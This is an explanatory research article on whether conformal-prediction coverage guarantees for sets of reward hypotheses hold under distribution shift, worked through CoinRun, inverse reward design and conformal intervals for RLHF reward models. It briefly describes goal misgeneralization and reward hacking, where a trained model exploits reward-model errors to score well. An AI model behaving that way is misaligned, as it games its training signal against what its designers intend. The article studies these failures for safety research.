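# Can coverage guarantees for a set of reward hypotheses survive distribution shift?

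## What does it mean for a set of reward hypotheses to cover the intended reward?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns to act by collecting reward. A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each step, based on the state the agent was in, the action it chose and the state it reached. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. The value of a policy under a reward function is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards usually counting for less.

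For many real tasks, nobody can write down a reward function that never encourages the wrong behaviour, so researchers often have the agent learn one from people. The goal is to learn the intended reward, the function that correctly scores outcomes by what the designers want. Nobody observes this function directly, but people's judgements of particular outcomes (labels, scores or comparisons) are evidence about it.

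An agent that is unsure of the intended reward can keep several reward hypotheses. A method's hypothesis class contains every hypothesis it can consider before seeing any data, and its candidate set contains those it keeps after seeing the data. The agent can act cautiously with respect to everything in the candidate set, but this helps little if the intended reward is missing. Coverage is the probability that a set contains the true item, which here is the intended reward. A designer would like a guarantee of high coverage that still holds when the agent meets situations unlike those in the data.

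### Why several hypotheses survive the data

More data may not narrow the candidate set to a single reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) model a data source as a function f that takes the intended reward, R₀, and returns what the learner observes, such as an expert's behaviour. Any other reward function R with f(R) = f(R₀) fits the data perfectly, however much data arrives.

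Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose we modify a reward function by adding a bonus when the agent enters certain states and subtracting it when the agent leaves them, with the right adjustment for discounting. The rewards change but the best policies stay the same, so anyone who only wants a good policy doesn't need to tell the original function from the modified one.

Problems arise when reward hypotheses agree on the data but imply different behaviour elsewhere. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross dirt and grass. She forgets about lava, and because her test terrain had none, a function that punishes lava heavily would have produced the same behaviour in every test as one that ignores it. In the paper's method, the robot therefore treats the written reward as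 evidence about the intended one and keeps as candidates all the functions that would have worked about as well on the test terrain.

### The worst-case rule

Having kept these hypotheses, the robot has to do something with them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample a set of reward functions from the robot's beliefs and pick the path that does best under whichever sampled function scores it lowest. This is the worst-case rule. Writing V(π, R) for the value of policy π under reward R, and C for the candidate set, the rule chooses the policy that maximises

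min over R in C of V(π, R).

In the lava example, the rule sends the robot round the lava because at least one surviving hypothesis penalises entering it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) explains that when C is a finite list, finding the best policy is a linear program, a standard and tractable optimisation problem. Work on robust reinforcement learning usually calls C an uncertainty set and takes it as given. For instance, under the definition in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent assumes that the unknown reward lies in a prescribed set.

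That assumption carries the whole protection, as two lines show:

- If R₀ is in C, then V(π, R₀) ≥ min over R in C of V(π, R), for every policy π.
- If R₀ is not in C, the inequality can fail, and V(π, R₀) can be as low as the environment allows.

The first line only restates that no member of a list is below the list's minimum. It needs no statistics and no assumption about the environment. This makes the rule attractive, because the value the agent actually delivers is at least the worst-case value it computes, provided it predicts the consequences of its actions correctly.

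A candidate set that doesn't contain R₀ still gives some protection if it contains a reward function close to R₀. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani et al., 2023) defines a family of distances between reward functions. The distance is zero exactly when two functions rank all policies the same way, and a small distance limits how much value an agent can lose by optimising one function in place of the other.

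Two functions can rank policies identically but differ in scale and zero point, which matters because the worst-case rule compares raw numbers across hypotheses. A hypothesis whose scores are all a thousand points above the rest will never set the minimum, so including it in C doesn't affect which policy is chosen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues faced a version of this problem because the zero point of their terrain features was arbitrary and the chosen path depended on it. They gave all the hypotheses a common reference point, for example by making each one score the starting state at zero.

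A drawback of the rule is that a robot that avoids all unfamiliar terrain would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) argues that worst-case policies are generally conservative. It prefers to minimise regret, which counts a low score against a policy only where some other policy would have scored higher under the same reward. Other work in this area also uses regret (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) builds it into training), but somebody still has to supply the set of rewards or situations over which regret is computed.

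### The coin game

The platform game CoinRun illustrates the dependence on coverage. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left, dodges obstacles and collects a single coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels like these and then moved the coin. The agents generally ran past it to the right-hand end.

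*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) describes two reward hypotheses that fit every training level. One gives reward when the agent first gets the coin, and the other when it first reaches the right end of the level. These are the same event in training, where the coin is always at the right end, but they become different events once the coin is moved.

In the original game, taking the coin ends the level, so an agent can't take it and then keep running. Suppose instead that the level continues and that the coin is now off the direct route. Suppose also that reaching a goal promptly is worth 10 and reaching the right end after a detour is worth 7. These numbers are invented, but one would expect a detour to lower the value.

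| Policy on a level where the coin has moved | Value if the reward is "reach the coin" | Value if the reward is "reach the right end" | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run straight to the right end | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Fetch the coin and stop | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fetch the coin, then run to the right end | 10 | 7 | 7 |

With both hypotheses in the candidate set, the worst-case rule picks the last policy, which earns the designers 10 if they meant the coin and 7 if they meant the right end. If "reach the coin" is deleted from the set, the rule uses only the column for the right end, so it picks the straight run and calculates a guaranteed value of 10. The designers, who wanted the coin, get 0. Nothing in the calculation shows the error. The training levels couldn't have revealed it either, because all three policies produced the same run there and earned 10 under either hypothesis.

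An agent that can randomise between policies can do a little better in the worst case. Running straight to the end with probability 3/13, and otherwise taking the detour by the coin, yields about 7.7 under both hypotheses. Grand-Clément points out that an agent that saw its reward as it played could do better still on some problems, by trying an action once and learning from the reward which hypothesis is true. The usual worst-case rule assumes the agent gets no such feedback, as is the case once its designers have stopped scoring it.

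However, coverage alone is easy to achieve, because a set containing every conceivable reward function is certain to contain the intended one. If we add to the coin game the hypothesis "stay at the starting point", which gives 10 to a character that never moves and 0 to one that does, all three policies in the table have a worst case of 0. The rule can then no longer choose between them. A useful candidate set has to be small enough for the rule to guide the agent, but excluding hypotheses risks excluding the intended reward.

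### Splintering and extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the company Aligned AI, has terms for what happens when the coin moves. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer he co-wrote, starts from the observation that most human concepts label bundles of features that normally occur together. Death once meant that the heart had stopped. That definition worked as long as a stopped heart went along with permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain, but then surgeons learned to stop hearts and restart them. Model splintering is this kind of change, in which the features no longer occur together and the old definition stops working. Concept extrapolation responds to it by extending the concept to the new setting while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

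In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, Armstrong gives his standard example of an AI that learns its goal from videos of happy people. The reward functions "make people happy" and "make videos of happy people" both fit the videos, but a powerful system that maximised the second might fill the universe with such videos. Armstrong concedes that the second fits best, since it describes the training data exactly. He believes that a system with a good model of the world would find that the first fits almost as well, but says he has not proven this.

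He has the system first generate the possible extrapolations, then choose among them, or settle on a cautious mixture if it has no basis for choosing. In the coin game, the training levels reward only the combination of "reach the coin" and "reach the right end", so the system must generate each as a separate hypothesis. Armstrong and colleagues suggest showing a person a picture of success under each hypothesis and asking which one is right. Their fallback is a "prudent" agent that maximises the average of the two rewards. In the table above, averaging also favours the detour by the coin, with 8.5 against 5 for each of the other policies, but unlike the minimum, the average is not a lower bound on the value of the true reward.

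Coverage is a demand on the generating step. If the intended extrapolation never enters the set, no amount of care in choosing will recover it. (The demand also presupposes that there is a correct extrapolation to find, and Armstrong allows that a concept sometimes has one natural heir and sometimes several.)

### Covering judgements and covering functions

There are two different things that a statistical guarantee might cover. One is the correct judgement of a new case. Let X be a situation and Y the judgement that a person would make of it. A prediction set A(X) is a set of possible judgements for that one case, and the guarantee, in the form that Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, state it, is

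P{ Y is in A(X) } ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the error rate the user will accept and the probability runs over the data as well as the new case.

The other thing to cover is the reward function itself. A confidence set is a set of whole reward functions, built so that

P{ R₀ is in C } ≥ 1 − α.

The worst-case rule needs this second guarantee. A method that keeps only "reach the right end" predicts every human score correctly on levels with the coin in its usual place. Its coverage of judgements there is perfect, but its candidate set lacks the function the designers meant. Covering the function is a much stronger guarantee, because if C contains R₀, the scores that members of C assign to any situation, familiar or not, include the correct one.

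How well each guarantee holds in new situations depends on what changes. Distribution shift is any difference between the process that produced the data and the process that produces later cases. Covariate shift is a special case in which the mix of situations (the distribution of X) changes, but the correct judgement of each situation (the distribution of Y given X) stays the same.

Methods that correct for covariate shift typically require overlap as well, meaning that the situations met later also had a chance of appearing in the data. Tibshirani and colleagues put the condition formally: any group of situations with probability zero in the data must have probability zero later. Recent work such as *KMM-CP* (2026) starts from the same condition. (Offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed log of past behaviour, often uses the word "coverage" for overlap, which has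 nothing to do with whether a set contains the true item.)

Moving the coin is a covariate shift without overlap. The designers valued a coin in mid-level just as much during training as afterwards, but no training level could have contained one. How we classify the heart surgery case depends on how we describe the situation. If the description records only whether the heart has stopped, then the correct judgement of a stopped heart has changed, so this isn't covariate shift. If it also records the state of the brain and the presence of a surgeon, the correct judgement of each full description can stay the same, but overlap fails. Adding detail to the description makes covariate shift a more plausible assumption, but it also makes overlap harder to achieve.

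Guarantees about reward functions depend on a different assumption, realizability, which is that the intended reward belongs to the hypothesis class. This depends on what a method can express before any data arrives, because data can only narrow the class. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not expect their own method to perform well unless the robot's initial beliefs give weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They note that if their robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, its simple reward functions would be unlikely to represent the true one well. In the coin game, suppose that every function in the class depends only on the character's position relative to the ends of the level. Then none of them can express "reach the coin", and no number of training levels would reveal the problem, since "reach the right end" fits every training level.

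## How does conformal prediction earn its guarantee, and what does exchangeability do?

Conformal prediction is a well-developed statistical method for covering one judgement at a time. It takes any predictive model, good or bad, and turns its single answers into prediction sets with at least the coverage the user chooses. According to Tibshirani (2022), in *Advances and Challenges in Conformal Prediction*, the idea apparently grew out of conversations in the 1990s between Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Vladimir Vapnik. The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size and any data distribution, but it requires an assumption about how new cases relate to old ones.

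### The procedure

Practitioners use split conformal prediction more than any other version, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes it in full. Suppose people have rated a robot's runs from 0 to 100, and the designers want to predict the rating of a new run with 90% coverage, so the accepted error rate α is 0.1. They proceed as follows.

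1. Set aside n of the rated runs as a calibration set, and fit a model f to the others by any method.
2. Give each calibration run a misfit score, which is higher the worse the model fits that run and its rating. A common choice is the size of the model's error, |Y − f(X)|.
3. Sort the n misfit scores and take the kth smallest as the threshold, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new run X, keep every rating y whose misfit score, |y − f(X)|, is no higher than the threshold.

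With 99 calibration runs, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest misfit score. If that score is 8 and the model predicts a rating of 70 for the new run, the prediction set contains every rating from 62 to 78.

If people label runs instead of rating them, the misfit score can be minus the probability that the model gives to a label, and the prediction set then keeps the labels with high enough probability. If ratings are noisier in some situations than in others, dividing each error by an estimate of the local noise gives wider intervals where the ratings vary more.

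These choices affect how useful the sets are, but the coverage guarantee is the same for all of them. In Tibshirani's simulations with 200 data points and 2,000 features, several quite different regression methods all had coverage almost exactly at the 90% target. The less accurate models produced longer intervals.

### The rank argument

In the proof, let S₁ to S₉₉ be the misfit scores of the calibration runs, and let S₁₀₀ be the misfit score of the new run paired with its correct rating, which nobody has observed yet. Assume for now that no two scores are equal.

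1. The prediction set contains the correct rating exactly when S₁₀₀ is no higher than the 90th smallest of S₁ to S₉₉.
2. This happens exactly when S₁₀₀ is among the 90 smallest of all 100 scores.
3. S₁₀₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. (This line uses exchangeability.)
4. The probability that the set contains the correct rating is therefore 90/100.

Only the claim about ranks depends on where the data came from. The rest is counting and holds for any 100 numbers. If reordering the 100 cases leaves their joint probability unchanged, the new case has no tendency to score higher or lower than the others, so its rank is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. If the new case came from a different process, its score might nearly always rank near the top, and the 90% guarantee would no longer hold.

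Without ties, coverage with n calibration cases lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For 99 cases and a 90% target, that range is 90% to 91%, and coverage is exactly 90% because k needs no rounding. For 100 cases, k rounds up to 91, so coverage is 91/101, or about 90.1%. Ties can raise coverage but cannot lower it below the target.

The "+ 1" in the formula for k accounts for the new case, which matters in small samples. For 90% coverage with ten calibration cases, the ninth smallest score is too low a threshold, because the new score would fall at or below it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. The formula gives the tenth smallest instead, which raises coverage to 10/11, or 91%. With eight cases or fewer, k is larger than n, so the threshold is infinite and the procedure returns every possible answer.

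The same argument explains why the designers hold the calibration runs out of training. A model usually fits its training data better than new data, so the new run's error would tend to rank high among the training errors. Full conformal prediction, an older version of the method, avoids the split by adding the new run to the training data and refitting the model once for every rating that run might have. This restores the symmetry but takes much more computation.

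Exchangeability means that every ordering of the data is equally likely. It is a weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data. I.i.d. draws are exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, which are not independent because each card dealt changes what remains. Inspecting the calibration set alone cannot establish exchangeability, because the assumption also concerns a case outside that set.

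### Coverage for the calibration set actually drawn

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. A design team has only one calibration set, and its misfit scores may happen to be unusually low, which would make the threshold too low. The team would like to know what share of future judgements its own threshold will cover.

*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) gives a two-parameter guarantee of the kind learning theorists call PAC, for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, coverage on future cases is at least a stated level. The guarantee requires i.i.d. cases, and if the misfit scores are also continuous, the distribution of the coverage has an exact form.

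Each misfit score can be converted to its percentile in the distribution of all such scores. The percentiles of the 99 calibration cases are then independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The threshold's percentile is the share of future cases that score no higher, which is the coverage. The coverage therefore behaves like the 90th smallest of 99 independent uniform random numbers, which has a Beta(90, 10) distribution.

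With 99 calibration cases, true coverage varies across calibration sets with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of √(0.09/101), or about three percentage points. Roughly 90% of calibration sets give a true coverage between 85% and 94%, and about 6% give less than 85%. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation shrinks to about one point.

A team that wants to be 95% sure of at least 90% coverage can use a stricter threshold. With 99 cases, it should use the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th, which leaves about a 2.5% chance of falling short. (The 94th smallest would leave about 6%.) Vovk also gives a formula that needs no Beta or binomial calculation, but for the original threshold it guarantees only about 78% coverage with 95% confidence, whereas the exact calculation gives about 85%. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives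 the same result from mathematics that predates machine learning, by treating the method as a version of the statistician Samuel Wilks's classical tolerance intervals.

Exchangeability alone is not enough for the PAC version. If someone shuffles exactly 100 rated runs, all with different misfit scores, and deals 99 of them as the calibration set, the one remaining run is fixed. Average coverage over shuffles is still 90%, but for any particular calibration set it is either 0% or 100%, because the threshold either covers that run or doesn't.

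Full conformal prediction lacks a PAC guarantee even for i.i.d. data. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a misfit score for which the fraction of training sets with zero coverage is close to α. They call the construction highly degenerate and unlike anything used in practice, so the result limits what can be proved more than it suggests the method will fail.

### Average coverage and coverage case by case

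Even with a lucky calibration set, 90% coverage is an average over the situations that come up. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predicted ranges could have 95% coverage on average and still be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as coverage for older patients is above 95%.

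Ideally, the set would contain the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α for each situation x separately. Vovk, following work by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution when every exact situation has zero probability of recurring.

Angelopoulos and colleagues argue as follows. For any situation x and any answer y, however absurd, we can alter the real distribution slightly so that it produces exactly the pair (x, y) with a tiny probability ε. Under the altered distribution, y is the correct answer at x, so a method with the desired guarantee must include y there with probability at least 1 − α. But a sample of n cases from the altered distribution looks like a sample from the real one, except with probability at most nε. Since ε can be as small as we like, the method must also include y at x with probability at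 least 1 − α under the real distribution.

The choice of y was arbitrary, so the same holds for every answer. For numerical judgements on an unbounded scale, the prediction set therefore has infinite expected length. For labels, the set must contain on average at least a fraction 1 − α of all labels. The method is no better than one that ignores the data and returns every answer 90% of the time and nothing otherwise. This result holds under every distribution of the kind described, including smooth and simple ones, because the guarantee has to hold under all the others too.

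Weakening the guarantee doesn't help much. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. An ordinary conformal method achieves this if its average coverage is set to 99.5%, because even if all its errors fell in one such subgroup, they would affect at most 5% of it. The resulting sets are very wide, and they prove that no method can do substantially better. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) reviews these impossibility results and the weaker targets researchers have pursued since.

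Average coverage limits how many situations can have low coverage. Colombo (2026), in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, shows that for any δ, coverage is at least 1 − α/δ in at least a share 1 − δ of situations, weighted by how often they occur. With α at 0.1, at least half of situations have at least 80% coverage, and at least four-fifths have at least 50%. At δ = 0.1 the bound reaches zero, so a tenth of situations could have no coverage.

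Designers can still guarantee coverage for each of a short list of groups if they fix the groups in advance. They compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases, and the rank argument then applies within the group. At 90% coverage, each group needs at least nine calibration cases. With fewer, its threshold is infinite and its prediction sets contain every answer.

### The coin game again

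The coin game shows what happens when exchangeability fails. Each case is a recorded run through a level, and the judgement is a person's verdict of "success" if the character took the coin or "failure" if it didn't. As in the earlier table, suppose that taking the coin no longer ends the level. The model has learned "right end", so it predicts "success" for runs that reach the right end and "failure" for the rest. The misfit score is 0 for the label the model predicts and 1 for the other.

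The designers calibrate on 99 ordinary levels, where the coin is always at the right end. The model makes no errors there, and all 99 misfit scores are 0. The 90th smallest score is therefore 0, so the prediction set for any new run contains only the label the model predicts. These one-label sets are right every time on further ordinary levels, so coverage there is 100%, rather than between 90% and 91%, because all the scores tie.

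Now somebody moves the coin, and a run reaches the right end without it.

| | Ordinary level, run reaches the right end | Coin moved, run reaches the right end and misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgement | success | failure |
| Misfit score of the correct judgement | 0 | 1 |
| Threshold | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction set | {success} | {success} |
| Coverage | 100% | 0% |

The prediction set is wrong on every run of this kind. More calibration data would not help, since 100,000 ordinary levels would give the same threshold of 0. The size of the sets doesn't reveal the errors either. A one-label set normally indicates a confident and accurate model, and these sets contain one label, just as they do on ordinary levels.

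The guarantee is that coverage is at least 90% if the 100 cases are exchangeable. These cases are not exchangeable, so the result here doesn't contradict the theorem. The moved coin is always in the hundredth position, so reordering the cases changes their joint probability. The proof relies on the new score being equally likely to take any rank, but on these runs the new score is always the highest of the 100. If someone had instead shuffled the odd level in among the 99 ordinary ones and then picked a level to predict, they would have picked the odd one 1% of the time, and coverage would have been 99%.

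Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a conformal prediction set is the list of answers that a statistical test does not reject. For each candidate answer, the test computes a p-value, which is the share of the 100 misfit scores, including the new run's own, that are at least as high as the new run's. The set keeps the answers whose p-value exceeds α. For the correct label, "failure", the p-value is 1/100, so the procedure discards it. But the test's hypothesis is both that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs and that its label is "failure". The procedure mistakenly treats the low p-value as evidence against the label, when in this case the exchangeability assumption was false.

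If we average over all levels with a moved coin, the failure looks milder, because some runs pick up the coin by accident. Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins, and it got the coin in 59% of them. A policy that only moved right got it in 55.5%, so most of the agent's successes were probably accidental. Prediction sets that were always {success} would thus have been right on about 59% of the agent's runs, well short of 90%. This average combines runs that got the coin, where the sets are always right, with runs that missed it, where they are always wrong.

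Restoring exchangeability would not by itself ensure coverage on the runs that miss the coin. Suppose that 2% of runs, both in calibration and afterwards, reach the right end but miss a moved coin, and that the model is right about all the others. The cases are now exchangeable, so the guarantee holds. About two of the 99 calibration scores will be 1, so the threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is still 0. Each prediction set still contains a single label, and average coverage is 98%, but coverage on the runs that miss the coin is still 0%. If ten or more scores are 1, the threshold rises to 1 and every prediction set contains both labels, even on ordinary levels.

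A few unusual levels can help more in training than in calibration. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made their agents much more likely to pursue the coin itself. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level generalised to coins anywhere. These results are encouraging about what agents learn from varied data, but they don't extend the conformal guarantee, which is the same whether a model has learned "coin" or "right end".

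Reweighting the calibration scores can correct for some shifts, but not for this one, which lacks overlap. Calibrating by group would have produced valid prediction sets if the designers had given levels with a moved coin their own group. With no calibration cases, that group would have had an infinite threshold, so its sets would have contained both "success" and "failure", which is correct but uninformative. However, the designers would have had to anticipate that the coin might be moved.

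## Can a guarantee about judgements become one about the reward function?

Suppose exchangeability holds, so a prediction set for the next run contains the correct judgement 90% of the time. The worst-case rule, however, needs a candidate set of reward functions that contains the intended one. A natural way to build this set is to compute prediction sets for several runs that nobody has judged yet, and keep every reward function whose scores fall inside all of them. Assume for now that people's judgements are always correct, so the judgement of a run equals the score the intended reward gives it.

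### Being right on many cases at once

The intended reward passes this filter only if every prediction set contains the correct judgement. Each set misses with probability at most 0.1, and the probability of at least one miss among m sets can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, 0.1m. Statisticians call this the union bound. It guarantees that the intended reward survives with probability at least

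1 − 0.1m.

This is 70% for three runs and nothing at all for ten.

The union bound is cautious, because it assumes only that each new run, taken alone, is exchangeable with the calibration runs. If 99 calibration runs and ten new ones are all exchangeable together, and no misfit scores tie, we can do better by extending the rank argument. The first new score falls within the threshold with probability 90/100. If it does, the next one does so with probability 91/101, and so on:

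(90/100) × (91/101) × … × (99/109) ≈ 0.37.

The filter would still discard the intended reward nearly two times in three.

The designers could lower the error rate for each set. At 1% per run, the union bound gives 90% coverage over ten runs, but the threshold is then the highest of the 99 calibration scores, and those scores can't provide a higher finite one. The highest of n + m exchangeable scores is among the n calibration scores with probability n/(n + m), so 90% coverage on m new runs takes at least 9m calibration runs. A thousand new runs would need at least 9,000 judged ones. A reward function has to score every situation the agent might consider, including those it would reach only under policies it ends up rejecting, so m can be very large.

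Coverage of each option separately doesn't justify the agent's choice between them either. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that such coverage doesn't guarantee that the set for the chosen action contains the outcome.

Another fix is to calibrate on whole blocks of runs. Suppose the designers have 99 blocks of ten judged runs, with each block from a different day. They score each block by the worst misfit score among its runs and set the threshold at the 90th smallest block score. The rank argument now applies to blocks, so with probability at least 90%, the worst score in a new block is within the threshold and all ten of its prediction sets are right.

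Runs within a block may depend on one another, for instance because they share a day's weather, but the new block must be exchangeable with the old ones. Ten hard cases that somebody picked by hand are not exchangeable with ten runs from an ordinary day. The method also doesn't reduce the number of runs needed, since 90% coverage takes at least nine blocks, or 9m runs.

If the filter started from a hypothesis class that includes the intended reward, the result is a confidence set, and a later shift can't undo its guarantee. However, the set constrains reward functions only on the runs in the block. For instance, a block of ordinary coin-game levels can't distinguish "reach the coin" from "reach the right end".

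If judgements were always correct, the designers would not need prediction sets. They could keep every reward function that matches the judgements they already have, and the intended one would certainly be among them.

### Judgements as imperfect labels

Real judges make mistakes and disagree, and conformal prediction covers whatever label the calibration data contain. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies cases where that label is a majority vote of experts, so the guarantee is about the vote. In dermatology, for example, confirming a patient's actual condition may take invasive and expensive tests, so datasets record doctors' opinions instead. On skin-condition images over which doctors often disagreed, sets calibrated for 72% coverage fell short by 10% on average when Stutz and colleagues checked them against the experts' own annotations.

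Suppose 60% of raters would call a certain kind of run a success and 40% would call it a failure. The vote is always "success", so the prediction set {success} always covers the vote, but it covers a randomly chosen rater's opinion only 60% of the time.

Stutz and colleagues replace the vote with labels drawn at random, in proportion to the experts' support for each. One draw per case preserves the usual guarantee, but the threshold then varies with the labels drawn. Several draws per case make the threshold steadier but break exchangeability, because multiple labels for one image are not separate cases. The coverage they can prove then drops from 1 − α to 1 − 2α (from 90% to 80% when α = 0.1), although the coverage they measured stayed close to 1 − α. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) recovers the 1 − α guarantee with a different kind of test statistic.

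All these guarantees concern the label experts would give. Stutz and colleagues say a guarantee for the true label is impossible, because nobody observes data labelled by the true distribution.

A bound on the judges' errors would turn a guarantee about their judgements into one about the correct answers. If prediction sets contain the judges' label at least 1 − α of the time, and the judges mislabel at most a share β of cases, the sets contain the correct label at least 1 − α − β of the time. With 90% coverage and 5% of labels wrong, that is at least 85%. Similarly, if ratings are never more than 5 points from the intended score, widening each interval by 5 points at both ends, such as from 62–78 to 57–83, makes it cover the intended score at least as often as the original covered the rating. But the judgements alone can't establish β or the 5-point limit.

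Raters' errors may also cluster in one kind of run. If the coin is too small to see in the videos, raters may label every run that reaches the right end a success. The prediction sets could cover these labels perfectly and still be wrong about every run that reached the end without the coin. Having more raters watch the same videos wouldn't correct these errors.

When people disagree for good reasons, the designers may want the reward to reflect the share who would approve of an outcome. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, shows that yes-or-no labels can yield a confidence interval for that share without assumptions about the distribution, but the interval is often too wide to use. If no exact situation recurs, any interval that covers the share with probability 1 − α must also cover the single label, 0 or 1, with the same probability.

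The reason is that two different worlds produce the same data when each run has only one label. In one, half of all people approve of each run. In the other, everyone approves of a random half of the runs and disapproves of the rest. The approval share of each run in the second world is 0 or 1, so an interval that is valid there must reach the ends of the scale.

Barber derives a minimum average length for such intervals that doesn't shrink as data accumulate. For 90% coverage, her formula gives the following values when the approval share is the same for every run:

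| True approval share | Minimum average length of the interval (the whole scale has length 1) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.05 |

Near-unanimous judgements therefore cause little trouble. For contested ones, the designers need either several judges per run, whose disagreements would rule out the second world, or an assumption about the approval function, such as smoothness. Conformal prediction is attractive because it makes no such assumptions, but they become necessary when the target is the function behind the labels.

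### Conformal intervals for reward models

Recent work on language models applies conformal prediction to reward models, which predict the score a person or some other reference would give a response. Developers train a language model to produce responses that its reward model scores highly, so the language model may learn to produce responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them.

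In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) put an interval around each predicted score and give responses with wide intervals less influence on training. The interval covers the score recorded in the dataset: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity level in PKU-SafeRLHF. The guarantee assumes that the new response is exchangeable with a calibration set drawn from the reward model's training distribution. They also prove a version that holds for each individual response, but only as the amount of calibration data approaches infinity, and only if the data are i.i.d., the model's estimates converge to the true distribution of scores and that distribution has a single peak.

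Their main results measure accuracy, not coverage, on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. On HelpSteer, the predictions explained 54.3% of the variance in scores within that half, compared with 52.7% for the best competing methods. This is useful evidence that the intervals help identify trustworthy predictions. However, the experiments mostly used fixed datasets, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe shift during training could make the intervals less reliable.

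In *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026), the coverage guarantee is for the reference reward, a number between 0 and 1 that is known from labelled data for some responses and unknown for the rest. Because responses change during training, the method reweights the calibration data to match. A language model judge reduces each response to a short summary. Coverage then depends on two assumptions: responses with the same summary have about the same distribution of reference rewards before and after the change, and every summary that occurs now could also have occurred in the calibration data. The first assumption would fail if the model being trained learned to write bad responses that earn good summaries.

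Related methods also cover recorded scores. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) covers the rating that human annotators gave, and *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) calibrates separately for each group of tasks, since a judge may be less accurate on some than on others. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) gives a one-sided bound for models that score steps of reasoning, again for cases exchangeable with a validation set. *RewardUQ* (2026) instead evaluates intervals by checking whether those for a preferred and a rejected response overlap.

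These intervals are not sets of reward functions, and the union bound applies to them too. Pan and colleagues illustrate their method with four responses to one prompt. If each response's interval has 90% coverage, the union bound guarantees only a 60% chance that all four are right.

### Calibration over tasks

A conformal method can cover a whole reward function if each calibration case is a whole task. Suppose a company has given robots 99 tasks and knows the intended reward function for each. A model predicts a task's reward function from its description. The task's misfit score is the largest difference between the predicted and intended functions across all situations in the task. The threshold is again the 90th smallest score. For a new task, the candidate set contains every reward function that differs from the prediction by no more than the threshold in any situation.

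If the 100 tasks are exchangeable, this set contains the new task's intended reward with probability at least 90%. No union bound is needed, because the misfit score already takes the worst case over all situations. The weakness is that somebody has to know the intended reward of 99 tasks. That is realistic if the unknown is, say, the travel time on each road, which a company can measure afterwards, but much less realistic if the unknown is what people want.

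*Conformal Inverse Optimization* (Lin, Delage and Chan, 2024) avoids this requirement by calibrating on decisions. Inverse optimization infers a person's objective from the choices they make. In the paper's main example, drivers choose routes according to how long they believe each road takes, and a company that sees only the routes wants to recommend good ones. The unknown objective is a list of weights, one per road.

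1. Fit a single estimate of the weights to some of the observed routes.
2. For each remaining route, find the weights closest in direction to the estimate that would make the driver's choice optimal, and record the angle between the two.
3. Choose a threshold angle by the conformal rule, and keep all weights within that angle of the estimate.
4. Recommend the route whose highest cost across the set is lowest, which is the worst-case rule stated for costs.

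If drivers and trips are i.i.d., the set contains, with at least the chosen probability, some weights that make the next driver's choice optimal. These need not be the weights the driver had in mind, let alone the true travel times. Lin and colleagues note that if each choice were consistent with only one list of weights, the method would amount to conformal prediction on the drivers' weights. To draw conclusions about true travel times, they also assume a limit on how far drivers' average beliefs are from the truth.

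In the coin game, for example, the single estimate might be "reach the right end". That function explains every run on ordinary levels exactly, so all the recorded angles are zero and the set shrinks to that function alone. The guarantee still holds for the next ordinary run, but the set doesn't contain "reach the coin".

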